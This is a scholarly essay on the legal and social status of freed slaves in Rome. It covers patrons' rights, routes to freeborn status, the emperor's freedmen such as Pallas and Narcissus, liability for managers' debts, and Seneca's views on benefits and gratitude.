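A master could not easily use a trust to secure a freedman's labour for his heir. One testator asked that a craftsman be freed to work for the heir. Papinian held that the craftsman did not have to promise any labour, and that no court should enforce the promise if he made one, because a private person could not alter public law (D. 38.1.42). Under another opinion, a freedman was bound if he had promised labour knowing that he could refuse, because his promise counted as a gift to the heir (D. 38.1.47). The Digest also allows a son who frees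 a slave at his father's request to have full patron's rights, including the right to labour (D. 38.2.29), but Koops attributes that exception to Justinian's reforms.

The *orcinus*'s exemption from supporting his patron's family is less certain. Koops infers it by analogy with a slave whom a trustee refused to free and a court then declared free. The law treated that slave as the dead master's freedman, and he seems to have owed neither support nor full deference. An *orcinus*, whom the master had freed directly, can hardly have been worse off. The argument is reasonable but still an inference, so the "no" in the table should have a question mark, like the three entries that already do.

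An *orcinus*, a slave freed by his master's will, was less independent if the heir was the master's child, who kept the patron's claim on the freedman's estate. For example, the cavalryman Antonius Silvanus freed Cronion by will. Cronion did not have to work for Silvanus's son, but if Cronion died childless and left 16,000 sesterces to a friend, the son could claim 8,000.

A slave who exposed his master's murderer received freedom as a reward, but the jurists disagreed about whether he became the dead man's freedman. Marcian held that he did (D. 40.8.5). Paul thought he was nobody's freedman (D. 38.2.4), so the master's family had no claim on the freedman's estate. Tryphoninus denied a patron's rights at least to a son who had left his father's murder unavenged while the slave found the killer (D. 37.14.23).

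### Who could enforce the bond

Patrons had better remedies than their freedmen. They could sue for promised labour and claim part of a freedman's estate, and Ulpian told provincial governors to hear their complaints against freedmen without delay. Severus and Antoninus also let a patron accuse an ungrateful freedman through an agent (D. 37.15.4). If a freedman had several patrons of equal standing and had wronged all of them, they had to agree before accusing him, which may have spared a few freedmen the charge.

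A freedman could sue his patron for grave insult only with the praetor's permission, and the penalty for summoning him without it was far more than a poor man could pay. But the freedman did not always have to start a case to rely on the patron's loss of rights. If the patron sued him for labour after refusing him food, he could presumably reply that the patron had lost the right to that labour. He would still have needed to prove that he had asked for food and been refused.

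If a freed porter who owed sixty days of work fell ill and his patron refused him food, the porter no longer owed the work and could leave his property to whomever he liked. The patron lost almost nothing by refusing, because the porter was too ill to work and had no property to leave, and the patron did not have to feed him. A goldsmith with a temporary illness was in a stronger position, because his patron stood to lose skilled labour and perhaps a good estate. The threat of forfeiture therefore worked best for freedmen who were likely to prosper, and worst for those who most needed help.

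Perry thinks the rules on support and treatment show that lawmakers expected patrons to help former slaves succeed as citizens. That may have been the ideal, but most surviving disputes over forfeiture concern the estates of dead freedmen. Caesidia Longina and Titia wanted to know who could inherit, and neither case helped a living freedman against his patron. The penalties for accusations were also unequal. A freedman who tried to bring an accusation against his patron could be sent to the mines, while a patron who falsely accused his freedman of a capital crime lost a possible inheritance.

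The rule against oaths of childlessness protected freed people more effectively than the rule on support. A patron who demanded the oath lost the estate he had hoped to secure by it, so he had no reason to demand it. The marriage law also released the freedman from the oath, so he could marry without asking his patron or a court for anything. Augustus wanted citizens to have children, so the state had its own reason to protect the freedman in this case.

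## Becoming freeborn: the end of freed status

A freedman remained a freedman even if his patron lost every right over him. He could vote, but Rome required its senators, its knights, and the councillors and magistrates of its towns to be freeborn, so he could not stand for office.

In AD 23 the senate required a knight to be freeborn, to have a freeborn father and paternal grandfather, and to own property worth 400,000 sesterces. A year later the *lex Visellia* offered citizenship to Latins who served in the watch and penalised freedmen who took honours reserved for the freeborn. Diocletian was still applying this law more than 250 years later. He wrote that a freedman who usurped a seat on a town council suffered legal disgrace, and that one who declared himself freeborn could face a criminal charge. Women could not hold office, but Augustus's marriage laws barred freedwomen from marrying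 senators.

### The Augustales

From about 12 BC, towns appointed *Augustales*, and inscriptions name some two thousand of them. VandeVoorde, in *Roman Citizenship of Italian Augustales*, describes the title as a local honorary position that went mostly to wealthy freedmen whose servile birth kept them out of office. The name refers to the emperor Augustus. Historians usually connect the Augustales with emperor worship, but they disagree about what the members did in it.

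*Two ornamenta are better than one* likens the position of Augustalis to a public career for the richest freedmen. Augustales had special seats at public events and their own insignia, and they received the second-largest share when a benefactor handed out cash. *A dedication to the Augustales at Herculaneum (AE 1979, 169)* argues that the institution let local authorities manage and exploit these freedmen's wealth. It also cites Mouritsen's view that the institution steered them away from displays of luxury that might offend the elite.

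Easton (2019), in *The Elusive Libertina Nobilitas*, is more sceptical, arguing that any standing freedmen acquired in these associations had minimal impact. The privileges raised a man visibly above ordinary citizens but did not get him onto the town council, however much he spent.

### The gold ring

The gold ring was the badge of a knight. An emperor who let a freedman wear one gave him the outward sign of a rank he could not otherwise enter. Augustus granted the right to Antonius Musa, the freedman doctor who cured him in 23 BC. By the second century the ring gave a freedman the general standing of a freeborn person. Diocletian explained that it let a freedman hold town office and gave him the appearance of free birth during his lifetime, but not the status itself.

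Paul held that a freedman with the gold ring counted as freeborn even though his patron could still succeed to his estate (D. 40.10.5), and Hadrian had ruled similarly. The grant therefore cost the patron no money, but Commodus still took the ring away from freedmen who had obtained it without their patrons' knowledge or consent (D. 40.10.3). Some patrons presumably resented seeing a former slave on the town council, even if they stood to inherit from him.

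A freedman who received the gold ring could keep the benefits he had as a freedman. Papinian held that if a testator had left maintenance to a group of freedmen, a member who later received the ring could go on collecting his share (D. 40.10.1).

Ulpian adds that women could receive both the ring and restoration of free birth (D. 40.10.4). His remark comes from a commentary on Augustus's marriage laws, so he may have been thinking of the ban on marriage between senators and freedwomen.

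### Restoration of free birth

Restoration of free birth (*natalium restitutio*) went much further than the grant of the ring. Scaevola had no doubt that a restored freedman had all the rights of a freeborn person (D. 40.11.3), and the patron lost his claim on the estate. Suppose a childless freedman left 120,000 sesterces to a friend. His patron could claim 60,000 if the emperor had granted only the ring, but nothing if the emperor had restored the man's free birth.

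The name of the grant implies that a freedman could get back a free birth he never had. The jurist Marcian explained that the freedman was returned to the free birth that all human beings originally had, not to his own, since he was born a slave (D. 40.11.2). This relied on the jurists' view that people were free by nature and that slavery came later, through human law. The emperor could therefore return the freedman to that original condition without denying that his mother had been a slave.

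By Marcian's reasoning, every slave had once shared in the same natural, original freedom, but only a freedman whom the emperor favoured could recover it.

The fiction also kept the grant of free birth separate from a claim to have actually been born free. According to Ulpian, a man whom the emperor restored to free birth because he said he was born free obtained nothing if his mother turned out to have been a slave (D. 40.11.1). He would presumably have had a better chance if he had admitted this and asked for free birth as a favour.

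Marcian wrote that emperors did not usually make the grant without the patron's consent, because the patron lost so much by it. This suggests that an emperor could override a refusal, but Modestinus wrote that the freedman had to obtain his patron's consent (D. 40.11.5). Paul also required the consent of the patron's son, since he saw no difference between wronging a patron and wronging the patron's children (D. 40.11.4).

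### Proving free birth in court

Some people who were taken for freedmen had never lawfully been slaves. Kidnappers sold free people, and parents abandoned babies whom strangers brought up as slaves. Evans Grubbs (2013), in *Between Slavery and Freedom*, explains that illegal enslavement did not take away a person's freeborn status. A person who proved in court that he was freeborn had therefore never had a rightful patron, and he needed nobody's consent.

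The claimant had to prove his case, and anyone still in slavery needed a free person to bring it for him. Courts tortured slaves who might know the truth. In AD 290 Diocletian told the governor of Syria that the torture was necessary to stop people of "sordid descent" from passing as freeborn. Relatives could sue even against the wishes of the person concerned, because the slavery of a kinsman brought grief and insult on the family.

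Not everyone welcomed such a suit, since a powerful patron could help an ambitious man more than free birth. Melissus, a scholar of Augustus's time, was freeborn, but his parents abandoned him as a baby and he grew up a slave. He came to belong to Maecenas, the emperor's rich adviser. When his mother tried to reclaim him, he refused and stayed with Maecenas, who freed him.

A freedman had five years from his manumission to claim that he was freeborn. If he found documents after that, he had to take them to the emperor (D. 40.14.2). If his claim succeeded, a decree of the senate let him keep what he had acquired independently since his release, but he had to give back what he had received from the person who freed him. Pomponius thought this included gifts (D. 40.14.3). A successful claimant might also recover the price of his freedom. When a court declared Nero's favourite Paris freeborn,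 Paris got back the money he had paid Domitia (D. 12.4.3).

A patron or master could abuse the procedure by losing the case on purpose. The state accepted a staged lawsuit for manumission by the rod but not for free birth, because a man whom a court declared freeborn could seek high office. Gaius writes that the senate acted under Domitian to stop indulgent masters from contaminating the state's highest order. Anyone who proved that a slave had won a verdict of free birth through collusion became the slave's owner (D. 40.16.1).

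Marcus Aurelius allowed inquiries into whether a verdict of free birth was collusive within five years of the verdict, and let outsiders bring them. Ulpian thought that the inquiry only had to begin within that period (D. 40.16.2). A verdict could be challenged for collusion only once (D. 40.16.5), and Marcus ruled that any review ended if the person declared freeborn died (D. 40.15.1). But if a freedman won his verdict against someone other than his real patron, the patron could still assert his rights (D. 40.14.1), even after five years if he had not known of the verdict (D. 40.14.5).

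A freedman who already had the gold ring risked losing it by going to court to be declared freeborn. Papinian discusses one who gave up the ring before winning his case. A court set the verdict aside within five years, and Papinian held that the freedman could not have the ring back (D. 40.10.2).

The table compares the three routes.

| | Gold ring | Restoration of free birth | Verdict of free birth |
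|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The emperor | The emperor | A court |
| Birth | Slave | Slave, but the law treated him as freeborn | Free |
| Patron's consent | Needed, at least from Commodus onwards | Normally needed | Not needed |
| Patron's claim at death | Continued | Ended | Had never been valid |
| What could defeat it | Lack of consent | A false story of free birth | Proof of collusion |

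### The children of freed people

Most families left freed status behind without a grant or a lawsuit, because children did not inherit it. In AD 239 the emperor Gordian told the petitioner Africanus that the child of a freedwoman is freeborn (C. 6.3.11, in *The Civil Law*). A child's status depended on the mother's. A freedman whose partner was still a slave had slave children, and if their owner later freed them, they became freedmen too. Two brothers could therefore differ in status for life, as Buongiorno thinks the sons of P. Aelius Ianuarius did.

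A freedman's freeborn son could enter the town council that had excluded his father. An inscription at Pompeii records that Numerius Popidius Celsinus rebuilt the temple of Isis at his own expense after an earthquake, and that the grateful councillors admitted him to the council without a fee. Celsinus was six years old, so the money must have come from his father, Ampliatus, who historians think was a freedman.

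Descent still mattered socially. The poet Horace, the freeborn son of a freedman, complains in his *Satires* (1.6) that everyone carped at him for his father's status, first when he commanded a legion as a young officer and again when he became a friend of Maecenas. He praises Maecenas for not caring who a man's father was, provided the man himself was freeborn. That condition would have excluded Horace's father, who had brought him to Rome and given him the education of a senator's son. Horace adds that a strict censor would have struck him off the senate's roll for lacking a freeborn father, and that he would have deserved it.

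Emperors were inconsistent about admitting freedmen's sons to the senate. According to Suetonius, Claudius gave senatorial rank to a freedman's son, but only after a knight had adopted him. Nero refused for a long time to admit any freedmen's sons.

By the late second century a freedman's son could become emperor. Pertinax, born in AD 126, was the son of a freedman who traded in timber or wool. According to his ancient biography, he sought his first military post through his father's patron, a former consul, so the bond with a patron could benefit the next generation. He later held posts reserved for knights, although the rule of AD 23 should have excluded him, so emperors had evidently stopped insisting on it. Marcus Aurelius made him a senator and consul. The historian Cassius Dio says that some people objected to his obscure family and quoted a line of tragedy about what wretched war brings.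 Pertinax became emperor in January 193. The palace guard murdered him within three months, after he had tried to restore discipline, and his birth does not seem to have been the reason.

### The stain of slavery

Mouritsen writes of a "stain of slavery" that stayed with people after they were freed. In his view, Roman unease about freedmen was essentially moral and had little to do with their wealth. Romans thought slavery degraded the people who endured it, so they worried about letting them into free society.

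Mouritsen finds the same reasoning in modern scholars who condemned slavery. Henri Wallon, a French abolitionist, wrote in 1847 that ancient slavery was inherently evil, and thought it therefore corrupted its victims and made them dangerous once free. In 1927 Mary Gordon wrote of a moral taint that would cling to freedmen's descendants. Mouritsen also finds it paradoxical that Romans complained bitterly about freedmen but kept creating more of them, when they could have stopped. He therefore separates their public moralising from their private practice, since individual owners evidently found manumission worthwhile.

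The law partly supports his view. Modestinus wrote that a freedman with restored free birth counted as if he had never borne the stain of slavery (D. 40.11.5). His word for "stain" is *macula*, which Scott translates as "infamy". The stain could be removed in law only by treating the slavery as if it had never happened. But if Romans had seriously believed that slavery permanently ruined a person's character, an emperor's grant would be an odd cure. In the legal texts, at least, the stain looks more like a mark of rank than a judgment on character.

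The careers of Horace and Pertinax suggest that the stigma of freed status weakened considerably in the next generation. Both met with sneers, but neither needed the emperor to change his status. But both men had unusual talent and powerful friends, so they are a poor guide to how neighbours treated the children of an ordinary freed shopkeeper.

### Justinian's grant to all future freedmen

Justinian first made it easier for patrons to give up their rights. Under a law of AD 529, a patron could release his freedman from patronage in a document, in a will or by saying so (C. 6.4.3). The release included the patron's right to inherit when the freedman left no will, which the older jurists had reserved for the patron. Sempronius's letter to his freedman Zoilus, which had failed to free Zoilus's estate from Sempronius's claim, might have worked under this law. Justinian explained that he would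 rather have freeborn people in his empire than freed ones. A released freedman still owed his patron respect, however, and the patron could still accuse him of ingratitude.

In January 539 Justinian went further in Novel 78 (translated in Scott 1932, *The Novels*), one of the laws he issued after completing his Code. It gave the gold ring and freeborn status to everyone whom an owner freed from then on, without a petition to the emperor. Justinian complained that individual petitions had caused harm and needless formality. The law did not make existing freedmen freeborn.

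Justinian compared his grant to an earlier emperor's gift of citizenship to all his subjects. He credited the earlier gift to Antoninus Pius, but Caracalla, also called Antoninus, made the empire's free inhabitants citizens in AD 212.

Novel 78 also helped some children born while their mother was still a slave. If a man freed a slave woman who had borne him children and drew up a marriage contract with her, the children at once became free, freeborn and his heirs, without his having to free them separately. Justinian reasoned that a man who had made their mother his lawful wife could hardly want to leave his children in slavery.

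The new freeborn status resembled the old gold ring more than restoration, because patrons kept their rights unless they waived them. Justinian feared that owners would otherwise become more reluctant to free their slaves. He also insisted that freedmen respect their patrons, calling a patron almost a father to the person he had freed. A freedman who attacked, plotted against or seriously abused his patron became a slave again if the patron proved it, even though the law now classed him as freeborn.

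## Freedmen as agents of private patrons and of the emperor

Many Roman owners had former slaves manage their shops, ships and loans. Such a man had often handled the owner's money for years, so the owner knew his abilities. A freedman who refused to manage his patron's property also risked a charge of ingratitude. The *lex Aelia Sentia* relaxed its age limit for a slave whom the owner wanted as a business agent, so legislators evidently thought a free agent could sometimes do what an enslaved one could not.

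A freedman could sue a customer who did not pay, and suppliers could sue him. But the patron lost some control, because a freedman, unlike a slave, acquired goods for himself and then had to hand over what he had bought for his patron.

### Who paid a manager's debts

Under the old civil law, an owner kept what his slave acquired but did not have to honour the slave's promises. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that outsiders were therefore reluctant to deal with slaves. The praetor gradually created six claims against owners, three for the whole debt and three for a limited sum.

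The most useful claim against the owner of a business was the *actio institoria*, named after the *institor*, or manager. It made whoever had appointed the manager liable in full for any debt the manager ran up in that business. According to Gaius's *Fourth Commentary* (The Latin Library), the manager could be the owner's slave, somebody else's slave or a free person, so the action also covered a patron who appointed his freedman. The owner could warn customers not to deal with the manager, but Ulpian required the warning to be a legible notice in front of the shop, in the local language (D. 14.3.11).

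If a slave traded on his own account, creditors could bring the *actio de peculio*, a claim limited to the value of the peculium. The owner first deducted whatever the slave owed him. Ulpian justified this by presuming that the owner, as the most diligent creditor, had already sued his own slave (D. 15.1.9, in Scott). Creditors could also claim whatever the slave had spent for the owner's benefit. In Gaius's example, a slave borrows ten sesterces, pays five to his owner's creditor and spends the other five on something else. The owner owes the first five in full, but the second five only if the peculium can cover them. Gaius says nobody would be foolish enough to try to prove what was in the peculium if he could bring the claim based on a manager's appointment instead (4.74).

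The slave's release did not make him liable for these debts. Ulpian held that the claim on the peculium could not be brought against a freed slave (D. 15.2.1), so the creditor had to sue the former owner within a year of the release. Pomponius held that the peculium could still grow or shrink during that year, for example when animals were born or died (D. 15.2.3).

Suppose a slave called Hermes buys wheat on credit for 10,000 sesterces, and a quarter of the wheat feeds his owner's other slaves. His peculium is worth 6,000 sesterces after the owner's deductions. The owner then frees him and lets him keep the peculium. The table shows who owes the wheat dealer what.

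| When the dealer sues | Hermes managed the owner's shop | Hermes traded on his peculium |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Owner: 10,000 | Owner: 8,500 |
| Within a year of the release | Patron: 10,000 | Patron: 8,500 |
| More than a year after it | Patron: 10,000 | Patron: 2,500 |
| For a new order of 10,000 after the release | Patron, if Hermes still manages the shop, or Hermes himself: 10,000 | Hermes: 10,000 |

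The 8,500 consists of 2,500 for the wheat that the owner's slaves ate and 6,000 from the peculium. The claim based on the owner's benefit had no time limit, so the dealer could recover the 2,500 even after the year had passed. The claim based on a manager's appointment had no time limit either. Papinian held that when an owner freed a slave who took deposits at his bank and kept him in the same job, the owner's liability did not change (D. 14.3.19).

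A patron who let his freedman keep the peculium might therefore have to pay 6,000 for property he no longer held. Heirs faced the same risk when a will gave away a peculium, and the jurist Pegasus advised that the recipient give the heir security against the creditors. A living patron could presumably ask for the same security.

Creditors could also bear part of the cost of a slave's freedom. If Hermes had promised to pay for his release and still owed 2,000, and the dealer afterwards sued his patron, the patron could deduct that sum too (D. 15.1.11), leaving 4,000 in the peculium for the dealer.

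A person who lent a slave the price of his freedom was in a worse position, because Ulpian did not count the borrowed money as part of the peculium and held that the owner gained only the excess of the price over the slave's value (D. 15.3.3). If a slave worth 4,000 borrowed 5,000 and paid it all to his owner, the lender could recover only 1,000 from the owner. He had to rely on the freedman to repay the rest voluntarily, unless he obtained a new promise after the release.

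### Who answered for a theft

If a slave stole something or caused damage, the victim sued the owner, who could either pay or hand over the slave. Lawyers call this noxal liability. Gaius thought it unjust for an owner to lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's misconduct (4.75).

The liability followed the wrongdoer. The victim sued the buyer if the owner had sold the slave, or the freedman himself if the owner had freed him, and nobody could hand the freedman over any longer (4.77). Liability for damage by an animal also passed to its new owner (D. 9.1.1, trans. Scott), but an animal, unlike a freedman, could never become the defendant.

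Suppose that Hermes also stole silver worth 2,000 sesterces from a customer. The penalty for a thief who was not caught in the act was double the value, or 4,000. While Hermes was a slave, his owner would probably pay if he thought Hermes was worth more than 4,000, and hand him over if not. Once Hermes was free, he owed the 4,000 himself and his patron owed nothing. His release therefore moved the liability for the theft to him but left the debt for the wheat with his patron. This might leave the victim worse off, because a penniless freedman could not pay and could no longer be handed over instead.

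A master could never sue over a theft by his own slave, even after the slave was freed (4.78). This is another reason a master might insist on seeing a manager's accounts before freeing him.

### The emperor as owner and patron

Writing tablets found near Pompeii record that in June AD 37 a slave called Hesychus lent 10,000 sesterces to Gaius Novius Eunus, a freedman who dealt in grain, and took 7,000 *modii* of Egyptian wheat as security. Hesychus belonged to Evenus, a freedman of the imperial house. By September 39 he belonged to the emperor Caligula and had the additional name Evenianus, after his previous owner. Presumably Evenus had died and the emperor, as his patron, had taken over Hesychus along with other property.

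Emperors acquired slaves through inheritance, purchase, confiscation and birth in the household. Pierangelo Buongiorno explains in Schermaier's volume that these slaves passed from one emperor to the next. The emperor's freedmen owed their labour to whoever was emperor, even if somebody else had freed them. Claudius, who ruled from AD 41 to 54, had a claim on Callistus, whom Caligula had freed, and on Pallas, a freedman of Claudius's mother Antonia. The law gave such men no special privileges, and one handbook explicitly applied the age rules of the *lex Aelia Sentia* to the emperor's slaves.

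Under Claudius, Narcissus was in charge of the emperor's letters (*ab epistulis*), Pallas of his accounts (*a rationibus*) and Callistus of petitions (*a libellis*). Any wealthy Roman might have a slave or freedman for his correspondence and another for his accounts. The emperor's letters went to governors and army commanders, and his accounts included revenue from the provinces.

The historian Cassius Dio reports that in AD 43 Claudius sent his freedman Narcissus to Gaul, where the army was refusing to cross to Britain. When Narcissus tried to address the soldiers from the general's platform, they shouted "Io Saturnalia!", after the festival at which slaves dressed up as their masters, and then followed their own general. Five years later, Claudius's wife Messalina went through a wedding ceremony with another man. According to Tacitus, Narcissus obtained command of the palace guard for one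 day and ordered her death while Claudius hesitated. The freedmen then backed rival candidates to be the next empress, and Claudius married Agrippina, Pallas's choice.

### The honours for Pallas

In AD 52 Claudius proposed penalties for free women who lived with slaves and told the senate that the freedman Pallas had devised the measure. Barea Soranus, the consul-elect, proposed giving Pallas the insignia of a praetor and 15 million sesterces. Cornelius Scipio also wanted to thank him publicly, on the grounds that Pallas was descended from the kings of Arcadia yet let himself be counted among the emperor's servants. Claudius replied that Pallas was content with the honour and would remain in his former poverty. According to Tacitus, the senate then put up a bronze inscription praising Pallas for his old-fashioned thrift, although he owned 300 million sesterces (*Annals* 12.53).

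If that figure is right, the senate had offered Pallas a twentieth of what he already had, and his fortune was 750 times the minimum required of a knight. The insignia gave him the outward marks of a senior senator, but he had no seat in the senate and was still legally a freedman.

More than fifty years later, Pliny the Younger came across Pallas's tomb on the road to Tibur, just outside Rome. Its inscription said that the senate had voted him the insignia and the money for his loyalty and duty towards his patrons, and that he had accepted only the honour. Pliny told his friend Montanus that it was better to laugh than to be angry (Ep. 7.29). He then looked up the decree in the senate's records and found it so extravagant that the inscription seemed modest (Ep. 8.6). He wondered whether the senators had been joking or were merely wretched, and was glad not to have lived in those times.

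Tacitus names the senators, which Pliny does not, and the names make the story harder to interpret. Soranus later died as one of Nero's victims, and Tacitus described him and another victim as virtue itself. If such a man proposed the honour, he seems more likely to have acted from fear of Claudius or a wish to please him than from respect for Pallas. Tacitus does not say whether Scipio's speech about the Arcadian kings was flattery or mockery.

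### Their fortunes and their falls

Dio says Narcissus had 400 million sesterces, more than Pallas. Pliny the Elder considered Pallas, Narcissus and Callistus all richer than Crassus, whose wealth was proverbial under the Republic. Neither Dio nor Tacitus explains how anyone knew the totals, and such round numbers sound like gossip. But papyri confirm that Pallas and Narcissus owned estates in Egypt, which later belonged to the emperors.

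Suetonius reports that when Claudius complained of being short of money, someone joked that he would have plenty if his two freedmen made him their partner. Callistus's former owner had once put him up for sale among the worthless slaves. The philosopher Seneca later saw this owner waiting at Callistus's door and being turned away while others went in.

Callistus apparently died of natural causes before Claudius. Narcissus had opposed Agrippina, who had him imprisoned and driven to suicide when her son Nero became emperor in 54. Tacitus says Nero did not want this.

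Pallas, who had supported Agrippina, lost his post the following year when Nero turned against her influence. He had obtained a promise that nobody would investigate his conduct and that his accounts with the state would count as settled, terms no ordinary steward could have expected. Later that year an accuser charged Pallas with plotting and named some of his freedmen as accomplices. Pallas answered that at home he gave orders only by a nod or a gesture, or in writing if he had more to say, so that he never had to speak to his freedmen. The court acquitted him. He died in 62, and people believed that Nero had poisoned him to get his money sooner.

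### Routine careers in the imperial household

Most of the emperor's freedmen never had this kind of power. Mouritsen, whom Buongiorno quotes, thinks that emperors had hundreds if not thousands of freedmen, and that only a handful reached the centre of power, for a relatively short period in the first century.

Paul Weaver's *Familia Caesaris* (1972) is a social history of the emperor's slaves and freedmen, based mainly on their inscriptions. Weaver found something like a regular career. A slave typically started as a junior clerk or assistant, was freed in his early thirties, and might then become a record-keeper, a department's deputy head or, in a few cases, a procurator who managed the emperor's property in a region. Stewards who paid out money (*dispensatores*) were usually not freed until their forties. The catalogue Weaver left at his death in 2005 has more than 1,600 numbered entries.

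Weaver also estimated that about two-thirds of these men's wives were freeborn, a much higher proportion than among the wives of other slaves and freedmen. The estimate relies largely on family names, which rarely prove free birth, but a high proportion is plausible because a secure job in the emperor's service would have made a slave an unusually good match.

Under Pallas's measure of AD 52, a free woman could live with a slave and keep her freedom if his owner agreed, but their children became the owner's slaves. Weaver argued that this let emperors keep the sons their slaves had with free women as the next generation of clerks. If he was right, the measure that earned Pallas his honours mainly served his patron's household.

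Inscriptions show the range of work freedmen did. Tiberius Claudius Bucolas was in charge of Rome's water supply. Titus Aelius Theodotus was an assistant in the office that dealt with the emperor's court cases. Tiberius Julius Optatus commanded a fleet, and his son became one of the two chief magistrates of his town, an office his father could not hold.

### Hostile senators and modern historians

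Tacitus and Pliny were senators, who had the most to resent when access to the emperor depended on a former slave. Vermote (2016), in *Identity and Stigmatisation*, distinguishes the "detached" narratives of Tacitus and Suetonius from letters such as Cicero's, which formed part of the writer's own dealings with freedmen. Pliny's letters on Pallas belong with the detached narratives because Pliny, born in about AD 61, had never dealt with him. Some modern scholars adopted the ancient writers' hostility wholesale. Vermote quotes W. Warde Fowler, who in 1908 called freedmen "a poisonous element of terrible volume and power".

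Otto Hirschfeld's history of the imperial administration, first published in 1877, used inscriptions to describe offices and their duties. Buongiorno follows this approach and thinks that Claudius nearly always chose his leading freedmen for their managerial and political skill. This is a useful correction, but it does not refute Tacitus, because freedmen or their families paid for most of the inscriptions and would not have recorded bribes on them. Pliny's tone is indignant, but he quoted the decree and the epitaph directly, so the honours are certain.

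Less famous freedmen sometimes had considerable power too. In AD 53 the senate gave the judgments of the emperor's procurators the same force as his own, and some of these procurators were freedmen. This mattered far more than Pallas's insignia to the people whose cases they judged. A later senatorial decree, which Buongiorno tentatively dates to AD 193, barred the emperor's freedmen and slaves, as well as soldiers and private individuals, from collecting goods from shipwrecks (D. 47.9.7). The senate probably mentioned the emperor's staff because some of them had been taking such goods.

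### Why emperors relied on freedmen, and why they stopped

A common explanation is that emperors trusted freedmen because freedmen depended on them. Unlike a successful senator, a former slave could not realistically hope to become emperor. His post lasted only as long as his patron wanted, and the patron might claim part of his estate. Stewards, who handled the cash, remained slaves longest, which fits this explanation.

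Freedmen who depended on the emperor could still turn against him. Callistus joined the plot to kill Caligula, the emperor who had freed him. The Jewish historian Josephus says that Callistus feared for his life and his great wealth, and had already begun to court Claudius. In AD 96 members of Domitian's household, including his chamberlain Parthenius and a freedman steward called Stephanus, helped murder him. The emperor's power to ruin such men gave them a strong reason to obey him, but also a reason to get rid of him if he frightened them.

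Later appointments are also hard to explain if emperors chose freedmen mainly for their dependence, because the knights who took over the senior posts depended on the emperor much less. In AD 69 the emperor Vitellius gave knights some of the posts that freedmen had held, and Domitian divided certain senior offices between the two groups. By Hadrian's reign (117–138) knights were running the great departments, while freedmen continued as deputies, clerks and managers of the emperor's estates.

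Hirschfeld connected the change with a new view of the emperor, in which his person was coming to matter less than the administration of the empire. Buongiorno thinks that Romans would no longer tolerate freedmen in leading political roles. Trajan seems to have been aware of the problem. When people hesitated to accuse his freedman Eurythmus, Trajan told them that Eurythmus was not Polyclitus, one of Nero's powerful freedmen, and that he himself was not Nero (Pliny, Ep. 6.31).

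The first emperors ran much of the empire from their own household, and they gave freedmen the letters and accounts because freedmen already did this work there. Freedmen's dependence on the emperor probably explains why he did not fear them as rivals for the throne, but it does not explain why he gave them this work. Knights took over once people regarded the posts as public offices that a respectable man could hold.

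### Whose power it was

Ancient authors often portrayed Claudius as controlled by his freedmen. Suetonius writes that he behaved like a servant rather than an emperor, and in Tacitus's account of Messalina's death, Narcissus makes all the important decisions. Even if Tacitus exaggerated, a passive patron clearly left his freedmen a great deal of freedom to act on their own.

Narcissus had no authority of his own. He needed Claudius's authority to command the guard for one day, and the soldiers in Gaul had jeered at him even though Claudius had sent him. He resembled a shop manager, whose contracts bound the owner because the owner had appointed him. Pallas's epitaph also gives loyalty to his patrons as the reason for his honours, though he could have boasted of his own achievements.

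The freedmen's wealth belonged to them more fully than their posts did. Pallas kept his fortune for another seven years after Nero dismissed him.

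## Freedom as a gift: Seneca on what freedmen and children owe

Ulpian says that patrons once made harsh demands on their freedmen in return for "so great a benefit" as the passage from slavery to Roman citizenship (D. 38.2.1). The praetor limited these demands but kept the premise that a freedman owed his patron something for life, because nobody could fully repay the gift of freedom.

Ulpian's word for benefit is *beneficium*. In *De beneficiis* (*On Benefits*), included in *Seneca's Essays Volume III*, Seneca asks what a *beneficium* is and when it creates a debt. He wrote the work after the death of Claudius, and he served Claudius's successor, Nero, as chief adviser for some years. He was a Stoic, and Stoics held that virtue was the only true good and that a slave could attain it as well as a free man. According to Griffin and Inwood, who also translated the work, he later wrote that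 philosophy teaches people above all to owe and repay benefits well.

### What makes an act a benefit

Seneca holds that a benefit is the giver's intention to do good, and that the money or consulship given is only its material (1.5–6). If a man rescues his friend from pirates and another enemy then captures the friend, the friend can no longer enjoy the benefit, but he has still received it. A small gift from a poor man who gives gladly can count for more than a fortune from someone who grumbles.

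Seneca agrees with the jurists that freedom is a very great gift. He ranks first the things people cannot live without, such as rescue from an enemy or a tyrant. He ranks second the things without which death is preferable, and liberty is the first of these (1.11).

But for Seneca, even a great gift creates a debt only if the recipient could have refused it and the giver meant well. Someone who accepts a tyrant's present because he dares not decline it has merely obeyed (2.18). Seneca also mentions a man who tried to stab a tyrant but lanced his tumour. The tyrant recovered, but he owed his attacker no thanks.

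The first condition is awkward to apply to slaves, because most wanted freedom and would not have refused it. They had much less choice about the terms. A slave who would be freed only if he swore to work a thousand days could hardly decline the oath.

Seneca holds that children owe their parents even for benefits they did not accept freely. Parents swaddle struggling babies and make unwilling boys study, and he calls the benefits they force on their children the greatest of all (6.24). He does not explain why a gift forced on someone by a tyrant creates no debt when one forced by a parent does. The reason is presumably that small children cannot yet judge what is good for them, which a master could not say of an adult slave.

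### Why ingratitude should stay out of court

In Book 3 of *On Benefits*, Seneca asks whether the state should let people sue for ingratitude, as students did in the practice cases of the rhetoric schools (3.6–17). He thinks not. His main argument is that such a law would spoil both generosity and gratitude, because a gift becomes a loan if the giver can sue for its return, and "there is no credit in being grateful, unless it is safe to be ungrateful" (3.7).

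He adds that ingratitude would be hard to try and punish in court. A judge can establish whether somebody repaid a loan, but in a case of ingratitude he would have to guess at motives and compare the gift of an estate with the gift of a loaf of bread in a famine. He might also have to compare two men who each paid the same sum to save a debtor from slavery, one from his savings and the other by begging for the money. No date is set for returning a favour, so nobody can say when the ungrateful man has defaulted. If the favour was saving his life, any penalty short of death would be unjust, but executing him would turn the kindness into cruelty.

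Seneca also expects a law against ingratitude to make things worse. People would hesitate to accept help that could lead to a lawsuit. If trials showed how common ingratitude was, it would stop being shameful, as he claims had happened with divorce. He adds that the ungrateful man already suffers, because others hate him and he cannot enjoy what he received.

The practical difficulties are weaker support than the main argument, because Roman judges already put a value on insults and jurists already measured a freedman's labour in days. The main argument also has a weakness, since a law can set a minimum and leave people free to do more. Seneca relies on this point a few chapters later, when he argues that a slave can be generous to his master by doing more than he must. Likewise, a freedman who had worked every day he owed could still show his patron real gratitude.

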